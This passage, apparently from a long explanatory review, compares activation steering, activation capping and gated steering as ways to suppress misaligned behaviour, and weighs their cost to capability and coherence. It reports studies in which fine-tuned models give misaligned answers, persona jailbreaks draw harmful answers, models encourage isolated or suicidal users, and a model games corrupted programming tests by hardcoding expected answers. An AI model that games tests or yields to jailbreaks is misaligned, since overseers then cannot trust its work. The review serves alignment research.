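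The 10% limit is an upper bound on incoherence, so we can't tell from it how much each suppression reduced coherence. It is also fairly generous, since the same team allowed only 5% incoherence when choosing checkpoints during training. One garbled or irrelevant answer in ten may be acceptable in an experiment on what causes misalignment, but few people would tolerate it in a product.

The judge in this study sorts invalid answers into garbled, off-topic, refusing, and satirical or absurd. The paper calls the first two groups "incoherence" and all four "loose incoherence", and the limit on steering applies only to incoherence. The team replaces any answer in the four groups with a newly drawn one before calculating the misalignment score, which keeps broken text from making the model look safer. But if steering made the model refuse more often, neither the misalignment score nor the narrow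 incoherence rate would go up.

### Adding helpful-assistant features

In its follow-up post, OpenAI examined the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most in the misaligned models. This time it aimed to restore what fine-tuning had weakened, so it added each feature to the misaligned models at every token. It set the strength at 0.4 times the median activation length and did not tune it for individual features.

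Several features re-aligned the models, but all except one raised incoherence. The exception, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Its activation had fallen more than any other feature's. It responds to instructional and explanatory writing, and in conversations it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

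Adding a wanted feature may therefore harm capability and coherence less than subtracting an unwanted one. This comparison only applies when the two features have separate directions, as they do in a sparse autoencoder. With an ordinary persona vector, the two operations are the same. If the vector is the average evil activation minus the average good one, subtracting it is identical to adding good minus evil.

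When the directions are separate, there are two reasons to expect adding one to have a different effect from subtracting another. First, at most 64 of the 2.1 million features are active on any token, so the toxic persona is probably absent from most tokens. Subtracting it there produces a negative amount of a feature that normally ranges from zero upwards, and later layers were rarely trained on such activations. Adding a feature where it was absent switches it on, as often happens in normal use. Second, the original model activates the assistant persona at the start of every answer, and bad training reduced that activation, so adding the feature back should move the activations towards a state that later layers handle well.

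The other re-aligning features show the limits of this argument. They had also lost activation during the bad training, and OpenAI added them in the same way and at the same strength, but they made the models less coherent. Some of them are much narrower. The second strongest responds to death notices and expressions of remorse, and adding it to every token would plausibly spoil an answer about making money. A fixed strength of 0.4 may also have been too high for some features that would have worked at 0.2. So whether the model normally has a feature active while answering seems to matter more than whether the feature is added or subtracted.

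The two personas also haven't been compared under matched conditions. Steering strength was tuned up to a 10% incoherence limit for the toxic persona but held fixed for the assistant persona. Settling the question would require steering the same models to the same level of misalignment with each persona, then comparing the losses in capability and coherence.

Steering may still make a model worse at some tasks when its incoherence rate is below 1%. OpenAI used GPT-5 to describe how the steering changed the style of the answers. Adding the assistant persona made them "clear, neutral, practical advice", and subtracting it made them "creative, abstract, and whimsical". A model pushed towards practical advice might well write worse poems or play characters less convincingly, and a judge looking for garbled text wouldn't notice.

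### Repeating the experiment on open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated both kinds of steering on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one version of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice from the same field. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, usually 30 times each, and counted an answer as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

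Subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced Gemma 2's misalignment rate to close to 1% in all three fields. Adding features that the bad training had suppressed worked about as well. The results below are for the models trained on medical advice.

| Model | Feature added | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Incoherent before steering | Incoherent if trained on good advice instead |
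|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% | 7.1% | 1.7% |

For Llama, this is a fall from 55 misaligned answers in 240 to four. The models trained on security advice proved harder to repair.

Neither approach reduced incoherence. Vetter and colleagues take this as a sign that steering acts on misalignment specifically and not on the general quality of the answers. That seems reasonable, but it also means that a repaired model still has the incoherence that fine-tuning caused. Llama's medical fine-tune was three times as incoherent as its well-trained counterpart before steering, and steering did not narrow the gap.

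A fixed budget for incoherent answers can also be impossible to meet. Of the 12 misaligned fine-tunes, five gave more than 10% incoherent answers before any steering, and two of those gave 17.9%. Since steering didn't make the models more coherent, no strength could have brought those five within a 10% limit. For a damaged model, it makes more sense to limit the increase over the unsteered rate, for example to two percentage points.

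Arditi and Chen had earlier replicated part of the GPT-4o work on the same Llama and Qwen models. They removed ten misalignment-related features from a single layer instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Misalignment fell significantly, though not to zero, and the models stayed coherent.

A feature that causes a lot of misalignment when added won't necessarily remove much when subtracted. In the open-weight models Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that were best at causing misalignment failed to repair the models across the three fields. OpenAI found the reverse with many of its assistant features, which repaired misaligned models but did little to misalign an aligned one. A team that wants to suppress a trait should therefore test how well each feature suppresses it, rather than rely on a sweep that adds the trait.

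*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) offers a better way to choose candidate features. The study used 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers that one model had given to the same prompts. For each feature, it estimated how much the feature's presence had raised the probability of the misaligned answer over the aligned one. The top 100 features by this estimate included more that could steer the model away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation, and had a larger average effect. A more effective feature might need a smaller push and so do less harm, but the post reports no coherence figures to confirm this. A sweep is still necessary because the estimate relies on the effect of changing a feature being roughly linear, which is a poor assumption for the large shifts that steering uses.

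### What happens when the strength keeps rising

Bas and Novak's study shows the effects of steering too strongly. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20, towards behaviours that included personality traits, deception, speaking like a pirate, imitating Marie Curie and writing in capitals. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

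As the coefficient increased, the average trait score peaked at a low to moderate value and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Scores for misaligned behaviours and personality traits peaked lower than those for personas such as the pirate, and declined at smaller coefficients.

| | Steered Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
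| Average coherence | 49.3 | about 88 |
| Average relevance | 44.0 | 78.6 and 82.4 |

The two relevance scores for prompting are for Llama-3.1-8B and a GPT-4 model, the two models given a written instruction to adopt the behaviour. Relevance fell about as much as coherence did. Steered models often stopped addressing the user's request and only displayed the trait.

These averages are a poor guide to how much suppression harms capability and coherence. Bas and Novak added traits and did not measure suppression, and Izawa and colleagues found that adding a persona vector does more damage than subtracting it. The averages also cover all trials, so they appear to include coefficients at which the text was already incoherent, which a researcher who stopped at a set limit on damage would never use. The shape of the curves is more informative, because it means quality can start to fall while the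 trait score is still improving.

Bas and Novak found that computing a vector from more examples let them raise the coefficient further before quality collapsed. They suggest that ten examples are enough to find the rough direction, while 100 or more reduce the noise in it. As with the tilted vector in the earlier worked example, the closer the vector is to the intended direction, the less quality drops with each increase in the coefficient.

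### Costs in writing and marking short answers

Coherence scores and exam benchmarks leave out much of what people use language models for. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, tested persona vectors on school work. They used ten science and English questions, each with a marking scheme, from a public collection of short-answer tests for 13- to 16-year-olds. In Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, they added and subtracted a vector for each of seven traits, including evil, hallucination, sycophancy and humour. GPT-5.2 marked the answers.

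They used a coefficient of 2 for every vector, without testing other strengths, and applied it to the raw difference of means at a layer near the middle of the model. Raw vectors can vary in length, which may explain some of the differences between traits and models. In Izawa and colleagues' tests on another Qwen model, a coefficient of 2 was already high enough for a humour vector to ruin the text.

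With marks rescaled from 0 to 1, adding a trait changed Qwen3-4B's mean mark by an average of 0.172. The average change for Qwen3-32B was only 0.021, and none of its changes was statistically significant. The largest losses were 0.42, when the humour vector was added to Qwen3-4B, and 0.443, when the evil vector was added to gpt-oss-20b. Each is equivalent to losing more than one mark on a three-mark question.

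The results for subtraction are more relevant here. In Qwen3-4B, subtracting any of the seven vectors lowered answer quality. Subtracting the hallucination vector, which is supposed to make a model more factual, was among the most harmful. For many traits, steering in either direction made the answers worse. Wu and Henriksson conclude that persona vectors often disturb the model's representations in general instead of cleanly adjusting its style. But they tested only one strength, which may have been excessive, so it is hard to distinguish general disturbance from the effect of steering too strongly. The failures also went beyond tone, with steered answers containing invented evidence, contradictions and notes to self that the model should have left out.

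The damage depended heavily on the type of question. Adding traits to Qwen3-4B changed marks by an average of 0.261 on the English questions and 0.070 on the science ones. For Qwen3-32B, the averages were 0.105 and 0.010. Marks were especially sensitive on questions about interpreting literature, but hardly changed on one about how substances cross a cell membrane. A test of only factual questions with fixed answers would have missed most of the harm, so a sweep should include some open-ended tasks that resemble the model's intended use.

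Wu and Henriksson also had each model grade the same 4,500 answers, once without steering and once with each vector added or subtracted. Steering towards evil or rudeness lowered the marks, and steering towards good or optimism raised them. In the two Qwen models, the average mark never moved by more than 0.03. In gpt-oss-20b, subtracting the evil vector raised it from 0.525 to 0.758. A school that used this vector to make its marking assistant safer would have given about 0.7 extra marks per three-mark question on average, and a coherence test would not have detected the problem.

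Steering may not have made gpt-oss-20b's marks less accurate. Without steering, Qwen3-4B gave the same answers an average mark of 0.760, almost exactly what gpt-oss-20b gave after steering, so gpt-oss-20b may have marked too harshly before steering. Wu and Henriksson recommend checking each steered model's marks on answers that people have already graded, then correcting or rejecting any model that shifts the marks too far. A simple correction might remove much of the shift, because it was about the same for every kind of simulated student.

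## Capping activations at the edge of the normal range

Activation capping edits only the activations that have passed a set limit, so it should damage a model less than constant steering does. Lu and colleagues, who introduced the method, tested it against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and report a large fall in harmful answers with no loss of performance on four capability benchmarks. Anthropic, where several of the team work, calls the method "light-touch" and describes the models' capabilities as fully preserved. If that is right, developers can suppress bad behaviour with almost no loss of capability, at least in some cases.

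### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues cap activations along a direction that measures how close a model is to its default character, the helpful Assistant, rather than along one that represents a bad trait. They do this because they suspect that models behave worse after shifting to another character.

To find this direction, they used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, ranging from editor and consultant to ghost and oracle. They wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under every prompt gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model then sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play and no role-play. For each role with at least ten suitable responses, the team averaged the activations over all response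 tokens. They also collected 1,200 responses from the model in its default character, using either no system prompt or a neutral one.

The Assistant Axis is another difference of means, computed separately at each layer:

v = (mean default activation) − (mean of the fully role-playing role averages)

The team computed the axis for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Constant steering towards the Assistant end made all three models give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks. Steering away from that end made them more likely to take on other identities. For example, Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Steering strongly away from it often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

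Models also move along the axis without any steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

This drift is only moderately correlated with harm. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn of a conversation and asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between the first turn's projection and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, but both were about equally far from the Assistant, so a cap on this axis would restrict them to about the same degree.

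### Choosing the cap and the layers

The cap on this axis is a lower limit on the projection. Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 responses and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the limit. The 275 roles account for 330,000 of these responses, and most of the others appear to come from a parallel set of prompts that encouraged or discouraged 240 traits, such as calmness or sarcasm.

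Setting the cap at the 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving capability. That percentile was also close to the average projection of the default Assistant's responses, which the team took as a sign that it was a sensible cap.

The 25th percentile is a strange place to find the Assistant's average. The default Assistant lies near one end of the axis, and the model mostly plays other characters in the sample, so the Assistant's average should be far higher. Lu and colleagues also call a cap at the 1st percentile "stricter" than one at the 25th, although a floor at the 1st percentile would hardly ever take effect. Both statements make sense if they counted percentiles from the Assistant end. In that case, the floor is higher than about three quarters of the sampled responses, and the cap is much stronger than "25th percentile" suggests.

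The team found they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They applied the cap at every token and tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 adjacent layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, centred at various depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

### Scores before and after

The harm test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks covering 44 categories of harm. Each jailbreak was a system prompt assigning the model a character likely to comply, followed by a harmful question. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

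To measure capability, Lu and colleagues used 541 problems from IFEval, 1,400 from MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 1,000 from GSM8K and 171 from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills.

*Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article on the research from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives these scores:

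| Test | Model | Without cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% |
| Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 3 32B | 81% | 83% |
| EQ-Bench | Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 84.1% |

The two benchmark rows are examples of improvement. According to the article, the capped models otherwise kept their original performance on the four benchmarks.

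Lu and colleagues report that harmful answers fell by "nearly 60%", while Anthropic's summary says "roughly 50%". The scores in the table support the lower figure, since they fall by 51% in Qwen and 49% in Llama. Confusing relative falls with percentage points wouldn't explain the difference, because the falls in points are 42 and 32. The higher figure may come from the sweep, as the paper mentions a 60% reduction when describing how the setting was selected. Until someone explains the gap, 50% is the safer figure to use.

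Capping halved the rate of harmful answers, but the capped models still gave them to 41% and 33% of the jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, the three original models answered the same kinds of question harmfully at most 4.5% of the time. The claim of no capability loss therefore applies to a partial reduction in harm. Removing more of the harm might require a higher floor or more layers, which could reduce capability.

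It is also unclear how much more capability capping preserves than constant steering. Anthropic prefers capping because constant steering risks hurting capabilities, but the four benchmarks tested only capping. A direct comparison would need to test both methods at the same level of harm reduction.

### Choosing a setting on the test scores

Lu and colleagues chose the percentile and layers using the same harm and capability scores that they then reported. This makes the result look better than it should, because the chosen setting scored best partly by chance.

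Suppose 50 settings all halve the harm, and each truly lowers a benchmark score by one point. Chance also moves each measured score up or down, typically by about a point. If these errors are independent, the best-scoring of the 50 settings will on average appear to raise the score by more than a point, and a researcher who reports only that setting will conclude that the edit improved the model. The bias is probably smaller in a real sweep because neighbouring settings have similar errors, but it is in the same direction.

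A score of 81% on 1,000 problems has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so Qwen's two-point gain on GSM8K could easily be chance. For the 541 IFEval problems, the margin is between three and four points at typical scores. Testing both versions of the model on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise than these margins suggest. But in a side experiment, Lu and colleagues saw scores drop by 2–3% just from changing the software used to run the models, which is as large as many of the effects a careful user would want to detect.

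In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied constant steering to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, pushing each of seven behaviours up and down, for 56 combinations in all. For each combination, Raj chose the strength that changed behaviour most while keeping the loss on three benchmarks within a set limit. Raj then froze that strength and repeated the tests on questions not used to choose it.

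| Permitted loss on each benchmark | Combinations with a usable strength | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, the intended effect on behaviour carried over in 23 of the 24 settings, but only nine passed the capability test. Some of those failures may be due to Raj's strict rule, which required the pessimistic end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit. Even so, the results are reason for caution about any claim of zero capability loss that rests on the scores used for tuning.

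Performance outside the chosen benchmarks was worse. At the 3-point limit, GSM8K scores fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so most of the individual drops could have been due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large average drop.

These numbers don't transfer directly to capping, which is a different edit that Lu and colleagues applied to much larger models. Their benchmarks also included GSM8K, so they would have noticed a ten-point fall there. But with capping too, protecting performance on a few benchmarks only weakly protects everything else.

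Lu and colleagues ranked settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, which can hide a loss. A setting that raised GSM8K by 4% and lowered EQ-Bench by 4% would have tied with one that changed neither. The sum also gives the 171 EQ-Bench problems as much weight as the 1,400 from MMLU Pro, so noise in the smallest test has an outsized influence on which setting is chosen. These problems mainly affect the choice of setting, since the team reported the chosen setting's scores for each benchmark. Those scores make a large loss on any of the four unlikely, but a loss of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed.

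### How often the cap acts on ordinary text

Anthropic explains the small loss in performance by saying that capping changes activations only when they leave their normal range. But if the floor lies near the average projection of default responses, about half of those responses will average below it. Single tokens vary more than averages over a whole response, and the cap acts at 8 or 16 layers, so even a response with a high average will probably contain some tokens that the cap changes. Capping may therefore edit a large share of the tokens in an ordinary answer, including answers to benchmark questions. Counting the edited tokens would be an easy way to settle this.

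Frequent edits might still do little harm. Suppose five ordinary tokens have projections of 14, 18, 20, 22 and 26, and the floor is set at their average of 20. The floor raises the first two by 6 and 2 and leaves the other three unchanged, whereas constant steering with the same average effect would add 1.6 to all five.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
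| Original | 14 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 26 | 20 |
| Floor at 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 26 | 21.6 |
| Constant steering | 15.6 | 19.6 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 27.6 | 21.6 |

The floor moves two tokens, both to a value that is normal for the model. Constant steering moves all five and pushes the last one above the original range. If damage comes mostly from activations in unfamiliar regions, as Xu and colleagues assume in their account of steering, the floor should cause less of it. However, the floor also makes the first three tokens identical along the axis, so later layers lose any information in the differences between those tokens, which constant steering would preserve.

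If the benchmark scores hold up even though the cap edits many tokens, the models must have been able to do arithmetic, recall facts and follow instructions without the lower half of their usual range on this axis. That is a more interesting result than if the cap rarely acted, because it means that the later layers still worked despite frequent edits. It is also less reassuring about other tasks, since a cap that acts often could do more damage to any task that depends on the lower half of the range.

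### Role-play, creative writing and long conversations

Capping seems most likely to do damage when the model writes in character. Lu and colleagues found that models moved away from the Assistant when users asked for a specific authorial voice, made emotional disclosures, or demanded that the model reflect on itself. Gemma also drifted during some writing tasks. A user who asks for a ghost story told by the ghost wants the model to leave its default character, but the cap pulls it back.

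None of the four benchmarks measures this. None includes fiction writing, tests whether a model can stay in a harmless role, or rates the coherence of long, open-ended answers. IFEval comes closest because the model has to write something, but Izawa and colleagues found that its scores barely change until well after coherence has collapsed. In a better test, the capped model would play harmless characters and write in several styles, and judges would compare the results with the uncapped model's.

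Lu and colleagues took four conversations in which a model had behaved badly and replayed the same user messages with the cap on. In the first, the user tried to jailbreak Qwen by telling it to act as a broker of inside information. The capped model still accepted the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This suggests that the cap doesn't prevent role-play, although one character in one conversation is thin evidence.

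The other three conversations involved no jailbreak. One user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen, and another withdrew from other people and relied on Qwen alone. The third formed an attachment to Llama and then expressed suicidal thoughts. The original models encouraged all three. With the cap, Qwen was more measured about AI consciousness and nudged the isolated user towards other people, while Llama recognised the third user's distress and suggested seeking support from others.

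Unlike the benchmarks, these transcripts show capped models holding long conversations that remain readable and responsive. But they are four selected examples in which a human or another language model played the user, and nobody scored their coherence. The user messages were written in reply to the uncapped model and then replayed, so no user reacted to what the capped model said. Lu and colleagues also used the case studies to check the setting they had chosen, so these aren't fully independent tests.

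Readers can look for changes in style using Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a public demonstration that sends the same message to the default and capped versions of Llama and shows their answers side by side.

### Capping in other languages and on other traits

The axis is easy to reproduce. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, where 1 means the two directions are identical.

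They then repeated the procedure in 30 other languages and compared the model's default responses with the floor set by the English cap. The average English response lay above the floor, so the cap would leave it unchanged. In all 30 other languages, the average lay below the floor, generally by more for languages with less text on the web. The English cap would therefore push the average response up in all of these languages, even when the model was behaving normally.

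The cap would also push activations in a somewhat wrong direction in other languages. The similarity between the English axis and the other languages' axes ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, so in Swahili much of the edit would change something other than the model's Swahili version of the Assistant. Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap, so nobody knows whether it would make Swahili answers worse, safer or both. They suggest calibrating it separately for each language. Until researchers test this, the finding of no capability loss applies only to English.

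Capping also works on a direction for a specific kind of misbehaviour. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied reward hacking, or passing a test without doing the task the test is supposed to check. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. To check its capability, they also gave it the original, solvable problems.

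They computed a direction from the difference between reasoning in which the model committed to a cheat and reasoning in which it declined one. They then capped activations along this direction at layer 35 only, on every token of the model's reasoning. They also trained a second capping vector to make honest statements more likely and cheating ones less likely. Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the original ones. Capping cut cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of original problems solved.

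In that experiment, constant steering with another vector, which Meek and colleagues trained on the same examples, worked better than capping. Adding the vector to every reasoning token eliminated cheating in the test and left the model solving 82% of the original problems. Part of that increase may be luck, but there is no sign that the steering reduced capability. The choice of vector can evidently matter more than using a gentler formula, so capping isn't necessarily less harmful than constant steering. Adding rules against cheating to the prompt also worked well, reducing the cheating rate to 2%, although Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to weaken over long sessions.

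The thresholds chosen for programming tasks did not carry over to 400 questions in ordinary language, because the projections had a different distribution. The team set new thresholds using 91 of the questions and tested them on the other 309, so the reported results do not come from the questions used for tuning.

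## Correcting only the tokens that cross a boundary

Gated steering, like activation capping, changes a token's activation only if it falls on the wrong side of a boundary. Herbster and colleagues compared two gated methods of their own with constant steering, mainly for suppressing dishonesty and dismissiveness (cold, uncaring answers to people in distress). Gating usually preserved much more capability than constant steering, but in one case it preserved almost none, because ordinary text fell on the dishonest side of the boundary and so was steered too.

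The team has published two rounds of results. The first used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B and tested honesty about facts, such as whether the model would correct a user who believed a myth. The second, in the revised paper, replaced Qwen3-32B with Qwen3.6-27B and tested whether a model admits its earlier mistake. One of the gated methods did well on Llama in the first round and badly in the second.

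### Getting a direction and a boundary from one classifier

A difference of means gives a direction but doesn't settle where good activations end and bad ones begin. Logistic regression gives both. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the team's own summary of the revised paper, describes the procedure. It starts like a difference of means, with averaged activations from 50 scenarios that the model answers under both an honest and a dishonest system prompt. The team then fits a classifier that estimates how likely it is that an activation h came from an honest response:

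P(honest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Fitting the classifier sets the weights w and the constant b. Scaling w to unit length gives the steering direction, v = w/‖w‖. The estimated probability is one half where w·h + b = 0. Since w·h equals ‖w‖ times the projection ρ, this happens at

m = −b/‖w‖

and that value is the boundary. Nobody has to pick a threshold by hand, whereas Lu and colleagues had to try several percentiles for their cap.

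### One token under three methods

Suppose honest responses have an average projection of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, dishonest responses average −3, and the boundary is at 0. A token in a dishonest response has a projection of −2.

- Constant steering at α = 1 adds the gap between the two averages, which is 6, and takes the token to 4. It would also take an honest token from 3 to 9.
- The target method at α = 2 moves the token to two standard deviations above the honest average, which is also 4. An honest token at 3 stays where it is.
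- The mirror method at α = 1 reflects the token across the boundary to 2, and again leaves the honest token alone.

Herbster and colleagues used much stronger settings than these. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) reuses the Herbster team's honesty vector for Qwen3.6-27B and publishes the measurements behind it. Honest responses average 2.62 with a standard deviation of 0.55, dishonest ones average −2.76, and the boundary is almost exactly 0. The table applies the strengths Herbster and colleagues used for multi-turn honesty tests on this model.

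| Edit | Typical dishonest projection | Just below the boundary | Typical honest projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.8 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| Constant steering, α = 5 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 29.5 |
| Target method, α = 36 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 2.6 |
| Mirror method, α = 4 | 19.3 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

The target lies inside the aligned distribution, as the team's summary describes it, only when the coefficient is small. At α = 36, it is 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average, or about 11 by the wider spread of single tokens that Casey and colleagues measured.

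At these settings, the gated methods move a clearly dishonest token nearly as far as constant steering does. Any advantage in preserving capability or coherence must come from the tokens the gate leaves unchanged and, in the mirror method, from the small edits near the boundary.

The gate also steers many tokens even when the model has been told to behave well. Casey and colleagues gave the model 12 prompts that pressed it to lie. With the target method running, the gate steered 63% of the generated tokens under a malicious system prompt and 21% under an aligned one. This is partly because the classifier was trained on averages over whole responses, while the gate evaluates single tokens. Without steering, 29% of the tokens in honest answers fell below the boundary.

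### Choosing the operating point

Herbster and colleagues tested steering at every layer and at a range of strengths, and used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Among the settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of the unsteered model under a good system prompt, they chose the one with the highest trait score. If the unsteered model scores 94 for coherence, the steered one must score at least 84.6.

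The table gives the trait score followed by the coherence score at the chosen settings. The honesty and compassion columns come from the first round. The other two come from the revised paper, which added toxicity, a trait the team had not used while developing the methods.

| | Llama: honesty | Llama: compassion | Llama: non-toxicity | Qwen3.6: non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 92 / 94 | 80 / 94 | 89.2 / 93.5 | 91.6 / 94.4 |
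| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 11 / 91 | 30 / 88 | 19.6 / 85.5 | 20.8 / 91.4 |
| Constant steering | 88 / 94 | 78 / 87 | 85.0 / 90.5 | 86.0 / 92.1 |
| Target method | 84 / 90 | 75 / 91 | 83.1 / 93.9 | 92.0 / 94.3 |
| Mirror method | 84 / 93 | 71 / 95 | 79.0 / 91.4 | 93.3 / 94.6 |

All three methods undid most of the effect of the malicious prompt, and coherence fell at most seven points below the good-prompt baseline. On Llama, constant steering had the highest trait score every time. These scores alone give little reason to use a gate.

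Getting the model to admit mistakes again was harder than getting it to correct myths again. In the revised honesty test on Llama, the malicious prompt lowered the honesty score from about 93 to 23, and steering raised it to between 62 and 77, depending on the method.

The results in the table come from steering every token, including those in the prompt. When the team steered only the response, the target method's honesty score on Llama fell from 84 to 70, while coherence rose from 90 to 92. They suggest editing the prompt tokens weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to answer. The best layer differed between models (for honesty, around layer 26 of 80 in Llama and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B), so each new model needs its own layer sweep.

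### Capability on ordinary tasks

The rule for choosing the operating point limits only the loss of coherence, so Herbster and colleagues measured capability separately, on MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and a judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, the steered and unsteered models answer the same request and a judge picks the better answer, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means steering made no difference to quality.

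These are the AlpacaEval win rates for Llama in the revised paper:

| | Steering towards honesty | Steering away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steering | about 9% | 6% |
| Target method | about 9% | 44–51% |
| Mirror method | about 42% | 49–53% |

The ranges for toxicity cover every strength the team tried, and the other figures are for the chosen settings. Constant steering against toxicity had already fallen to 37% at α = 1, the weakest setting. At α = 3, the strength that gave the good trait score of 85.0, it won 6% of comparisons, even though its answers had scored 90.5 for coherence. (The team ran the AlpacaEval test at layer 29 and measured the trait at layer 26, but steering works well at both.)

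The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of text. The judge scored coherence on answers given under a malicious prompt, where most tokens needed some correction, while AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, where hardly any did. A sweep that measures damage only on the prompts used to provoke the trait can therefore select a setting that badly degrades the model's answers to ordinary requests.

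Win rates exaggerate small differences, since a model whose every answer is slightly worse could lose nearly every comparison. MMLU shows the size of the loss better, and the 16-point drop mentioned earlier shows that steering Llama towards honesty could do serious harm. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target method changed MMLU by only about 0.6 points when steering towards honesty and 2.5 when steering towards compassion. Constant steering towards compassion lowered the MMLU score at the chosen strength and made it collapse at higher strengths. MT-Bench was less informative. In the first round, all three methods stayed close to the unsteered score at their chosen settings, and only constant steering scored slightly lower at higher strengths.

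### Why the target method failed on Llama

The target method damaged Llama as much as constant steering did when the trait was honesty, but did almost no damage when the trait was toxicity. Herbster and colleagues traced this to neutral tokens, which appear in ordinary answers and are not meaningfully honest or dishonest. In Llama, the projections of many neutral tokens lie near or below the honesty boundary. The target method treats every token below the boundary as dishonest and moves its projection all the way to the target.

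In the earlier table, which uses the Qwen measurements, the target method moves a token just below the boundary (at −0.1) by 22.5 units, and the mirror method moves it by 0.8. This smaller correction is how the mirror method kept a win rate of 42% on Llama with the same kind of gate.

The classifier is trained only on honest and dishonest responses, so its training data doesn't establish where neutral text belongs. In Qwen3.6-27B, the lowest honest training response had a projection of 1.30 and the highest dishonest one −1.34, so any boundary between those two values would have sorted the training examples perfectly. With a boundary at 0, the target method would leave a recipe's tokens unchanged if their projections were 0.5 but move every one of them if their projections were −0.5. The team regards the failure as a quirk of the boundary in Llama and notes that it did not recur in Qwen.

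The choice of training examples probably contributed too. In the first round, which used examples about facts rather than the model's own mistakes, the target method's AlpacaEval win rate stayed near or above 50% on the same Llama model at every strength tested, and MMLU stayed within about three points of the unsteered score. The two rounds used the same formula but different examples to produce the direction and the boundary, so a good result for one gated vector may not hold for another.

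A researcher could fix this by recording projections on a few hundred ordinary, neutral answers and lowering the boundary until most of those tokens are above it. As long as the boundary stays in the gap between the two groups, it would still sort every training response correctly, though the gate would miss more of the mildly dishonest tokens. The team lists setting the boundary without a separate collection of neutral text as an open question. Since ordinary answers are easy to generate, collecting some seems worthwhile to avoid a 9% win rate.

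They say they are about 80% confident that gating substantially reduces the capability lost to steering, but only about 40% confident that gating could run all the time without someone first calibrating the threshold and choosing the layer for each deployment.

### Gates that use more information

A gate that uses only the current token can't distinguish a brief dip in an honest answer from the start of a lie. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) studied this by comparing gates that could each steer the same fixed share of tokens, in the same direction and with the same strength, so the gates differed only in which tokens they selected.

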